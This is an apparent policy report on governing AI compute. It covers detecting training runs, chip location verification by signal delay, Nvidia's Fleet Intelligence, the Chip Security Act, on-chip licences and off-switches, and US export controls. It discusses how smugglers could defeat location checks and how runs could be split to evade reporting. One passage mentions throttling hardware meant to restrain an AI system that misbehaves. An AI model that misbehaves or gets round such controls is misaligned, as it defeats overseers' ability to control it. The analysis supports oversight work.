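Under the EU's AI Act, only the developer has to notify the AI Office. The data-centre owner does not have to send a matching report, so the Office has no second record that would routinely reveal a developer's failure to notify.

No outside body appears to have publicly identified a training run that a developer illegally failed to declare. This is weak evidence that no such run has happened, because the American duty to declare large runs lasted 15 months, the European one began only in August 2025, and governments still rely on developers' own figures. It is equally weak evidence that detection cannot work, because nobody has seriously tried it on a real developer.

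### Training spread over many sites

Most of the methods above assume that a large run takes place in one large cluster. Kryś and colleagues describe two ways that is changing. In what they call distributed training, one company uses several distant data centres for the same run. In decentralised training, many separate owners contribute chips over the internet, with no central coordinator, or at least much less central control than usual.

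Both rely on data parallelism. Each site trains a complete copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to keep the copies alike. Ordinary training combines them after every step, which requires extremely fast links between the chips. Low-communication methods let each site take many steps between exchanges and can cut the traffic by a factor of up to about 500, so that an ordinary internet connection can handle it. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model on chips on several continents, with the sites combining their work only once every 38 minutes.

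By mid-2025, the largest models trained in a decentralised way had about 10 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 14.8 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V3, would take only about 9 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took several hundred times as much, by outside estimates. The decentralised models also scored worse than conventional ones of similar size, though their makers mainly wanted to show that the method works.

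Distributed training by a single company, however, had already been used for frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart the centres were. Both had ordinary commercial reasons for splitting the work, chiefly the difficulty of getting enough electricity in one place, and nobody suggests they were hiding anything.

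Splitting a run across several sites makes it harder to detect because each site is smaller. If ten sites shared the 90-day run at the American threshold, each would need about 3,700 H100s and 5 megawatts for its servers, a size that analysts often miss in satellite images. If the sites belonged to different cloud companies, each company would see a customer well below any reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking a bank deposit into small sums to avoid a report. If the sites exchange data only rarely, the pattern in network traffic is also fainter.

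Within each site, however, the chips still compute and synchronise at short intervals, so a power meter there could in principle detect this rhythm. The total compute also stays roughly the same, and somebody has to supply all the chips. Rahman and Tajdari point to a proposal for catching structured runs that would work only if each cloud company could reliably recognise training on its own machines. The companies would then have to share information about customers, which no rule requires them to do. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends recording how fast a customer computes as well as the running total, so that a customer who moves between providers can still attract attention.

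For an agreement that restricts training, Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of memory. If that were not enough, governments could lower the permitted size of these clusters, but they would then have to track more owners, and more intrusively. Internet providers could search for suspicious transfers between sites, but he expects that a competent adversary might disguise them, and intelligence agencies would then have to find them.

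## Locating AI chips: what was forecast and what was deployed

Inspectors would have much less searching to do if every AI chip could prove its location. This would help the United States enforce its export controls, which fail when a buyer in a permitted country passes chips on to a forbidden one, but it would not reveal what the chips were computing. Location is one of the simplest things a chip could report, so location reporting is an early test of the claim that engineers could build controls into chips within a few years.

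### The forecast of January 2024

CNAS started from security features already in commercial use. iPhones block unauthorised applications, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips also had many of the necessary features, but these would need hardening against anyone with physical access to the chip, such as a smuggler who has bought a server.

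The estimate of 18 months to four years is for the missing protection against tampering. CNAS expected tamper evidence to come first. Any attempt to interfere with the chip would leave permanent marks, which is enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Full tamper-proofing would come in later generations of chips and reduce the need for visits.

How much protection a chip needs depends on its owner. A large American company would spend little on cheating and fear being caught. A shell company that smuggles chips might spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, while a hostile state might not care who found out. The security CNAS wanted to add matters most against the shell company and the state.

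The table shows the dates the forecast implies if leading firms had started work when CNAS published the report, and if they started in December 2026. The last column adds the four years Ansari allows for wide deployment.

| Start of work | Hardened chips ready | Hardened chips widespread |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | July 2025 to January 2028 | July 2029 to January 2032 |
| December 2026 | June 2028 to December 2030 | June 2032 to December 2034 |

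The forecast period has not yet ended, even counting from the earlier start date. The further four years matter more for policy, because chips without the new hardware stay in use for years after firms start selling better ones.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made a much less demanding forecast. It concluded that chip firms could soon add a location check to their products using software alone, and that setting up the system and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. IAPS expected the method to help catch smugglers, but not to stop a determined state.

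### How a delay limits the distance

The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took. The longest possible distance between them is:

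distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a landmark to the chip and back, it had 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the landmark, or 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. Each landmark gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where the circles overlap.

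Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys a server and promises to keep it there. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 1,900 km away, so if the chip replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in China, whatever route the signal took. If the company has moved the server to Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, the reply will take at least 25 milliseconds. Relaying the request through a computer in Kuala Lumpur would not make the reply faster, because the signal would still have to travel to Shanghai and back.

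A GPS receiver can find its position to within a few metres, but researchers have built equipment for about $200 that feeds a receiver false signals, and satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. An internet address can be just as misleading, because the chip's owner can route traffic through another country.

The check can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. A slow reply may mean that the chip is in Shanghai, or only that the signal took an indirect route. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, roughly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. In its trials with real landmarks, IAPS found that chips at their reported locations would often fail, perhaps more than half the time, if the verifier assumed that signals travel at the speed of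 light in a vacuum, the physical limit.

Repeating the test helps when congestion caused the delay, because a single fast answer is enough. If the network route is always indirect, the landmark has to be closer to the chip. The test is harder to pass near a border. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a chip in Seoul must answer a landmark there within 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which leaves less than 0.7 milliseconds. The time the chip takes to sign its answer adds to the delay, so even a chip next to the landmark could miss a limit that tight.

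The simplest way for an owner to cheat is to delay the chip's answers, which widens the area where the chip might be. In one experiment that IAPS cites, attackers shifted a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of going undetected. A verifier can defeat this by setting a strict time limit and treating the chip's location as unproven whenever an answer is late.

An owner could also speed up the answers by renting dark fibre, a private optical cable that carries no other traffic. IAPS estimates that a strand from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. This would fool a verifier who calibrated the test to ordinary internet delays, but not one who assumed the full speed of light. Taking over the landmarks would be more serious. Researchers showed that an attacker who controlled a third of them could move the estimated position by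 about 700 km, which is a reason not to put landmarks inside China.

The remaining weakness is the chip's secret key. If a smuggler could extract it, a small computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the answers and return them on time while the chip worked in Shanghai. The software check therefore depends on the hardware protection that CNAS wanted. Without it, the check would still catch careless smugglers and those who lack the skill to open up a chip.

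### Compared with inspections and declarations

Export officials have traditionally relied on buyers' declarations and occasional visits. Declarations fail in the typical smuggling case because the paperwork for the first sale may be accurate. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told the AI news site Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them on to China. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had no reliable way of knowing where chips go after the first export.

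| Method | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's declaration | Where the buyer said the chips would go | The buyer may be the smuggler |
| Physical inspection | That particular chips are at a site on one day | Costly to repeat; owner can move chips afterwards |
| GPS | Position to within about 3 to 100 metres | False signals are cheap; reception is poor indoors |
| Delay check | That a chip is within tens to about a thousand kilometres of a landmark | Honest chips can fail; a stolen key defeats it |

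Inspections and delay checks work best together. If 100,000 chips were checked and half failed for innocent reasons, BIS could not examine the 50,000 failures one at a time. But chips in the same building share a network connection and tend to pass or fail together. If each building held 1,000 chips, the failures would come from about 50 buildings, and inspectors could visit those or put a landmark nearby.

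*Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026, also recommends delay checks backed by physical inspections. They judged each method on whether someone else could verify the result, how accurate and secure it was, and how easily a regulator could repeat it. They found this combination the most robust, ahead of other location technologies, stock-keeping software, and inspections by video or post.

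A location check is useful only to someone who knows where each chip should be, and that is hard to know when chips change hands several times. CSET's report therefore recommends that one body keep track of every chip's intended location, whether BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers. BIS would let companies try their own methods first, then choose a standard after a test period.

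### Could firms build it?

Developers had already demonstrated the delay check on Nvidia's H100 when Transformer described it in 2025. The part of the check that needs hardware support is proving the chip's identity cryptographically, which the H100 can do. Nvidia introduced its own product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made the software generally available in May 2026.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how Fleet Intelligence works. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The system supports the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It also confirms cryptographically that the parts are genuine and their configuration is unaltered, but only on the two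 newer generations. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system uses the servers' data and communication delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be.

The IAPS forecast that software could soon locate AI chips has held. Nvidia had a product within two years, and more than 100,000 chips were using it by November 2026. CSET is less optimistic than IAPS about the cost, which it expects to be "feasible but non-trivial". The two estimates may not cover the same things, since CSET's recommended system includes physical inspections.

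CNAS estimated how long it would take to harden a chip against its owner, and that forecast remains untested. Fleet Intelligence arrived 23 months after the report, within the forecast range, but it shouldn't count as a success for the forecast because customers choose whether to run it. An owner who wants to hide a chip can leave the program uninstalled or disconnect the server.

The industry's technical objection has weakened. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, a news article of 4 December 2026, Eastland recalls that Nvidia and other members of the Semiconductor Industry Association had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The association raised this objection in March 2026, three months after Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence. It may have been thinking of a legal duty to stop determined smugglers, which is much harder than helping honest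 customers prove where their chips are. The shortcomings CSET identified apply to that duty too, but CSET still judged that a tracking system could be deployed.

### Did firms want it?

Location verification for AI chips was not deployed for most of 2025, and since then there has mainly been political pressure for it. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the bill covered high-performance AI chips under two export-control classes and required "chip security mechanisms" before export. These could include export certificates, regular check-ins with a server to verify location, and software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had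 diverted a chip or tampered with it.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to explore location verification on advanced chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on a trip to Taiwan that year that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Tracking would have had little purpose if he had been right, but the White House disagreed.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to resist. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Within days, Nvidia publicly denied that its chips contained back doors or remote off-switches and argued against building them in. Replying to a landmark server's signal does not let anyone switch a chip off, and IAPS says the method lets owners prove where their chips are, without secret monitoring. But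 a Chinese customer has little reason to care about that distinction if it suspects that an American company will add more functions later.

American officials meanwhile found a way to track chips that did not need the chip firms' consent. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) relays a Reuters report that officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers were likely to divert. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) compares Nvidia's later requirements with its earlier assurance that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. The two are compatible, because customers know that they are running Fleet Intelligence. But the company had gone from rejecting built-in controls to promoting voluntary ones.

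In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that earlier that month the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. By early November, Nvidia was reportedly making its monitoring programme a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

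The Senate had by then added the Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Trump administration had worked with lawmakers on this and two other chip bills without endorsing them. Lawmakers were also pressing Nvidia about diverted chips and had called Huang to testify.

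On 30 November, the day before his first closed hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool to show BIS auditors which chips they had and where. Nvidia would also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

The timing suggests that Nvidia changed its policy because it expected a law. The company also had less to lose in China than a year earlier. Eastland reports that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 there and had told investors to expect no Chinese revenue. CNAS had proposed that the Commerce Department reward firms for building in the security features by promising them access to export markets. Nvidia acted when Congress was about to restrict its exports further, so its change of policy is poor evidence that firms would volunteer for the harder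 work on tamper-proof hardware.

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, approved adding the Act to the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the Act's supporters needed. Neither chamber had voted on the final text when Eastland reported this the next day, but the Act was likely to become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

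According to Eastland, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" on advanced chips sent abroad. But if the department accepted stock-keeping software, which is one of the methods CSET found less robust than delay checks, a company might comply without any physical proof of where its chips were.

### Does it stop diversion?

Nobody has published evidence that Fleet Intelligence helps stop chip smuggling. Nvidia reports that the tool covers 100,000 chips, but not how many of them turned up in the wrong place, stopped reporting, or led investigators to a smuggler. TecnoAndroid also notes that the figure measures how widely customers use the tool, not its effect. Those chips are about half of one per cent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The tool could cover a much higher share of the chips at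 risk, because many of the others are in the United States, where diversion is less of a concern.

The tool would have to catch cases like a recent one in Shanghai. Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a data centre there, and the manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. Blackwell chips can prove their identity, so the technology to detect the move existed, but it was journalists who uncovered it. There is no public record of whether those servers ever ran Fleet Intelligence, which was optional at the time.

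The new requirement would have helped in the Malaysian case only if the customer was a neocloud. The smuggling routes that Grunewald describes run through distributors and shell companies, which have no data centre and no reason to install anything. To find chips that never start reporting, Nvidia or BIS would need a list of every chip sold and its intended location, and somebody would have to follow up on the missing ones. Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

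Nvidia has not announced when the requirement takes effect or exactly how audits will establish a chip's position. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or penalty either. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a customer that doesn't comply. That would threaten a neocloud that wants to grow, but not a shell company that has already sold its chips. Nvidia also runs the system that would reveal failures in its own sales controls, the kind of conflict of interest that led CSET to recommend an outside operator.

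CSET thinks location verification would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but that its net value is limited by significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. IAPS likewise compares an imperfect check to an email spam filter, which is useful although skilled senders get past it. Both expectations are plausible, and Nvidia's requirement could soon test them. The most useful evidence would be the number of sites that failed the check and what inspectors found there. If most failures had an innocent explanation, the system would mainly be using up inspectors' time. If inspectors found no chips missing, smugglers might be avoiding the customers it covers.

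Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it. The feasibility argument looks weaker now that Nvidia's software covers 100,000 chips. Enforcement also does not need continuous tracking, since a smuggled server usually stays in place for months. The argument about users is stronger, because a chip in Singapore would pass the same location check whether it served an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China.

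## Metering, licensing and limiting computation on the chip

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing but cannot stop it from working. The Chip Security Act would not change this, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) points out. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced graphics processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

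CNAS proposed renewable licences in 2024. Since then, researchers have worked out in more detail how a chip could enforce them. They have also proposed chips that count their own operations, chips that can work together only in limited numbers, and a second processor that checks what the first one does.

### Counting operations

A meter on the chip could give an inspector a compute figure that does not depend on the developer's calculations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power use, and Ansari notes that a designer could add logic to enforce a maximum set by a licence. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so he considers this the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

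One chip's operation count is also little evidence about a model. In a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP on 37,000 H100s, each chip performs about 2.7 × 10^21 operations. A chip that spent those 90 days answering users' questions could have the same count. To get a model's total, somebody has to find out which chips worked on it and add up their counts without including any work twice.

### Licences that run out

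Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip whose owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, would each control a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as some of its additions or the routing of data. Each block would follow the same steps:

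1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authoriser, for example a regulator.
2. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key and returns the result, which is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuit. If the signature is genuine, the allowance rises by a set amount.
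4. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops until a new licence arrives.

An owner cannot reuse an old licence, because each one matches a single random number. The public key can check signatures but not make them, so the chip holds no secret worth extracting. To run the chip without a licence, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

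Petrie calculates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. At that size, ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be barely enough once designers add protection against physical interference. If the blocks had to be ten times larger, they would use 5 per cent of the chip's transistors, which a manufacturer would notice.

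Licences would also let the authoriser measure compute. A licence for one day at an H100's rated speed would cover about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would use up more than a million of them. The authoriser would know how much compute each owner had used, but not whether it had all gone into one model.

A RAND report that Ansari cites describes a milder version, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1 per cent of its performance. The report compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of a processor, so the idea of licensing a chip's functions is not new.

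The fastest route would be new firmware for existing chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. It would need the chipmaker's signature, so outsiders could not write it alone. It would also rely on the chips' existing, limited security, and smugglers would have good reason not to install it. Foster's licences could start this way on newly sold chips, but they would do little about chips that smugglers already hold.

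### Limiting how many chips can work together

Large training runs depend on fast links between chips, so a government could let a buyer use chips at full speed in small groups, for example to run finished models, but stop the buyer from combining them into a training cluster.

The Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on limiting a chip's communication outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the links between chips. Encryption could help verify which chips are working together and, if a regulation required it, cap their number. It would also protect the model from theft, which gives developers their own reason to want it.

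These limits have attracted some official interest. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, citing Reuters, describes a draft US export rule that might require a licence even for orders below 1,000 chips, unless the manufacturer monitored their use and prevented the buyer from linking them. A thousand H100s are far too few for a frontier training run, so the condition would matter mainly if a buyer combined many small orders.

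Low-communication training is the main threat to bandwidth limits. A limit strict enough to stop it might also severely slow ordinary scientific computing. Ansari found no published calculation of a limit that would block frontier training and spare legitimate work.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that all data and instructions pass through on their way into or out of an AI chip. It can encrypt this traffic, keep signed records and block work that breaks any rules in its firmware. A tamper-proof enclosure holds both the chip and the guarantee processor.

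FlexHEG could solve the problem of adding up counts across chips. The guarantee processors in a cluster would track each chip's operations, combine the counts without double counting, and sign the total. An inspector could check the signature without seeing the model or its training data. FlexHEG would do much of the checking as the work happens, whereas Shavit's scheme needs a trusted cluster to repeat parts of the training afterwards.

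When a chip's owner makes a claim about past work, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough that tampering with the enclosure leaves visible traces, because an inspector can find them later. When the owner makes a promise about future work, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip if somebody breaks in, because otherwise a government that no longer cared about being caught could open it and keep using the chip.

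They want the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because much AI development after 2030 may use data centres built before then. They roughly guess that the acceptable extra cost is 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent where regulations require the system, and 20 per cent with strong political support. Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give the best security but needs the manufacturer's cooperation. A third party might instead replace the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster. This could be quicker, but an attacker could detach the card more easily.

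Ansari asks how much sending everything through a second processor would slow the chip, and the published designs do not settle this. Putting control in one processor also creates a single point of failure, which Petrie's design avoids by using thousands of blocks.

### How far the designs have got

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms using a simplified form of the technology readiness scale, on which engineers grade inventions from 1 (an idea) to 9 (a proven product). Some mechanisms have different ratings for different versions.

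| Rating | Readiness level | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | A working prototype or product | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Engineering, but no basic research | Software location checks, a chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | A plausible design without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, flexHEG, off-switches |
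| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear way to build it | On-chip limits on linking, joint control of training runs by several governments |

His summary lists eight mechanisms that can be deployed now in at least one version, none of which requires a new chip. He also identifies six that would form the core of a treaty's verification system. Four of them (metering, proof of training, flexHEG and off-switches) still require research. Governments can already use the other two, inspections and supply-chain controls, in some form. A national regulator can demand records from its own cloud companies, but a rival government would have little reason to trust those records, so a treaty has to rely more on the hardware.

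These ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and he acknowledges that chip firms or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. At least one rating was generous when he made it, because he relied on the 95 per cent figure from the MIT Supercloud data to rate workload classification as deployable with cooperative cloud companies. The experiments later in 2026 give that rating better support.

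Neither Petrie's security blocks nor flexHEG had been fabricated or tested against physical attack when Ansari published his survey in April 2026, so the 2027 goal looks out of reach for any version built into the chip. Some related work was further along. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, commissioned the flexHEG reports, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power from outside. They also say that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing software to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Such software depends on a chip's protected mode. On the H100, that mode could not cover a job spread over several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that later chips would allow this.

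Ma, Forzani and colleagues at Princeton tested a way to slow a chip by degrees instead of stopping it (*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, July 2026). They simulated an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran language-model workloads. Cutting a memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The mechanism needed fewer than about 10,000 extra flip-flops, each of which stores one bit.

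A smaller cache slowed the model's processing of a prompt but hardly affected how fast it generated the reply, while longer memory delays did the opposite. The team wanted a way to restrain an AI system that misbehaves, but an expired licence could trigger the same restrictions. They tested inference, not training, and left it to others to decide what should trigger the slowdown. The work is useful evidence that the enforcement circuit could be small, but it doesn't address the harder problem of protecting that circuit from the chip's owner.

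### Chips sold before the mechanism exists

Off-switches built into new chips would not affect older chips, which would keep working and would at first make up nearly all of the world's AI compute.

Petrie and Aarne used Epoch AI's data on installed Nvidia chips to estimate the delay. They expect older chips to remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation goes on sale. They add roughly 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to put the mechanism into all leading designs, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. If they had started in December 2026, chips with the mechanism would have displaced the others at the frontier between about August 2030 and late 2034.

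The speed depends on how fast the total grows. If every new chip has the mechanism, total compute grows g-fold a year and no old chip wears out, the share without it after t years is:

uncovered share = 1 ÷ g^t

The growth rates below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Yearly growth in total compute | Uncovered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 6% |
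| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 1.2-fold | 83% | 69% | 48% |

If total compute doubles each year, the share without the mechanism falls to a tenth after about 3.3 years, which fits the range that Petrie and Aarne give. If the construction boom ended soon after the mechanism arrived, nearly half of all compute might still lack it four years later.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) replies that governments need to cover only the new compute entering the market, not every chip, because the uncovered share will then decline. This answer works if the danger always comes from the largest new models, whose developers need the newest chips, but not if it begins at a fixed level of capability. The table's percentages fall because the total grows, but the old chips remain. There are enough of them for many training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and better training methods would let their owners do more with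 them each year.

For this reason, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose registering AI chips that lack the mechanism and watching for secret stockpiles. They accept that small amounts of compute would escape, and think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. A law that announced the mechanism years in advance would give buyers a reason to stock up on chips without it.

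Ansari also sees a deadline, because governments can impose such designs only while a few firms in cooperating countries make the chips. In his pessimistic scenario, that leverage erodes by about 2032, and in his optimistic one it lasts until about 2036. If firms began developing hardened chips in December 2026, the chips would become widespread too late for the pessimistic scenario but in time for the optimistic one, based on the CNAS estimate and Ansari's four years for deployment.

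### Hackers, foreign buyers and the power to switch off

According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that building back doors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers". The worry is reasonable, since a system that can stop smuggled chips can also stop legitimate ones if the wrong person gains control of it. Petrie requires designs to prevent this, and Aarne and Petrie favour open designs that outside experts can inspect.

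Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the protected modes of commercial processors, and those modes mostly do not defend against an expert with physical possession of the chip. Ansari replies that governance hardware need not be perfect, as long as cheating costs a company or criminal group more than complying, and cheating by a state leaves evidence that inspectors can find. This standard works for verification, but not for an off-switch meant to restrain a hostile state, because the state can already use the chips by the time inspectors find the evidence.

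Foreign buyers may distrust the mechanism even if it is secure, as China's suspicions about the H20 suggest. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could design the system together, or that each bloc could build its own guarantee processor and the processors' outputs would always have to match. Neither side could then use a hidden function alone. Both would still need to trust the enclosure around the processors, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. The duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, but the greater obstacle is that governments that do not trust each other would have to cooperate.

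Industry executives say that even compulsory location tracking would discourage exports and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. An off-switch would presumably deter buyers more. O'Gara and colleagues think sellers might benefit, because a government that could monitor chips reliably might allow sales it would otherwise forbid. Which effect is larger depends on the buyer's alternatives, since a country that can buy comparable chips elsewhere will avoid the locked ones, while one that would otherwise get none may accept them.

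Engineering cannot answer the objection that the state issuing licences could abuse its power. It might withhold licences in a trade dispute or demand political concessions for renewing them. Ansari expects many countries to find this unacceptable whatever the technical merits. Petrie and others have suggested that licences should need the approval of all or most of a group of governments, but Ansari found no detailed design for such a system. A purely American licensing law, if that is what Foster proposes, would give one country that power. Congress may well consider it, since Foster's party won control of both chambers in November 2026.

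A chip that only signs records of its work would be easier for other countries to accept, because nobody could use it to shut down their data centres. Its records would show inspectors if a government broke an agreement, but that government could keep computing while others decided what to do.

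## Have export controls kept advanced chips from their targets?

Sastry and colleagues called compute excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. The largest test of this is the American effort, since 7 October 2022, to keep the best AI chips from companies in China. Those companies have still obtained advanced computing power by buying chips that American rules allowed, buying illegally diverted chips, and renting chips in other countries. Only the diversion evaded a ban on sales. The other two methods were largely legal until November 2026, so they are evidence of what the US government chose to forbid rather than what it was able to withhold.

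### What the rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of about 5,000 and links of 600 GB/s, met both conditions. Nvidia needed to change only one of these to avoid the rule, so it slowed the links to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 still did the arithmetic that matters for AI as fast as an H100, with a TPP more than three times the limit, and DeepSeek trained its V3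 model on H800s.

BIS closed this gap a year later. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the agency dropped the link speed criterion and restricted any chip above either the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could have combined many small chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "grey zone" just below the limits, where sellers had to notify BIS before exporting.

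Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the grey zone as well. The zone began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It does arithmetic at 15 per cent of the H100's speed but has faster memory. A model writing an answer has to read its parameters from memory for every token, so the H20 was much better at inference than its TPP would lead one to expect. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too, and it relented that summer.

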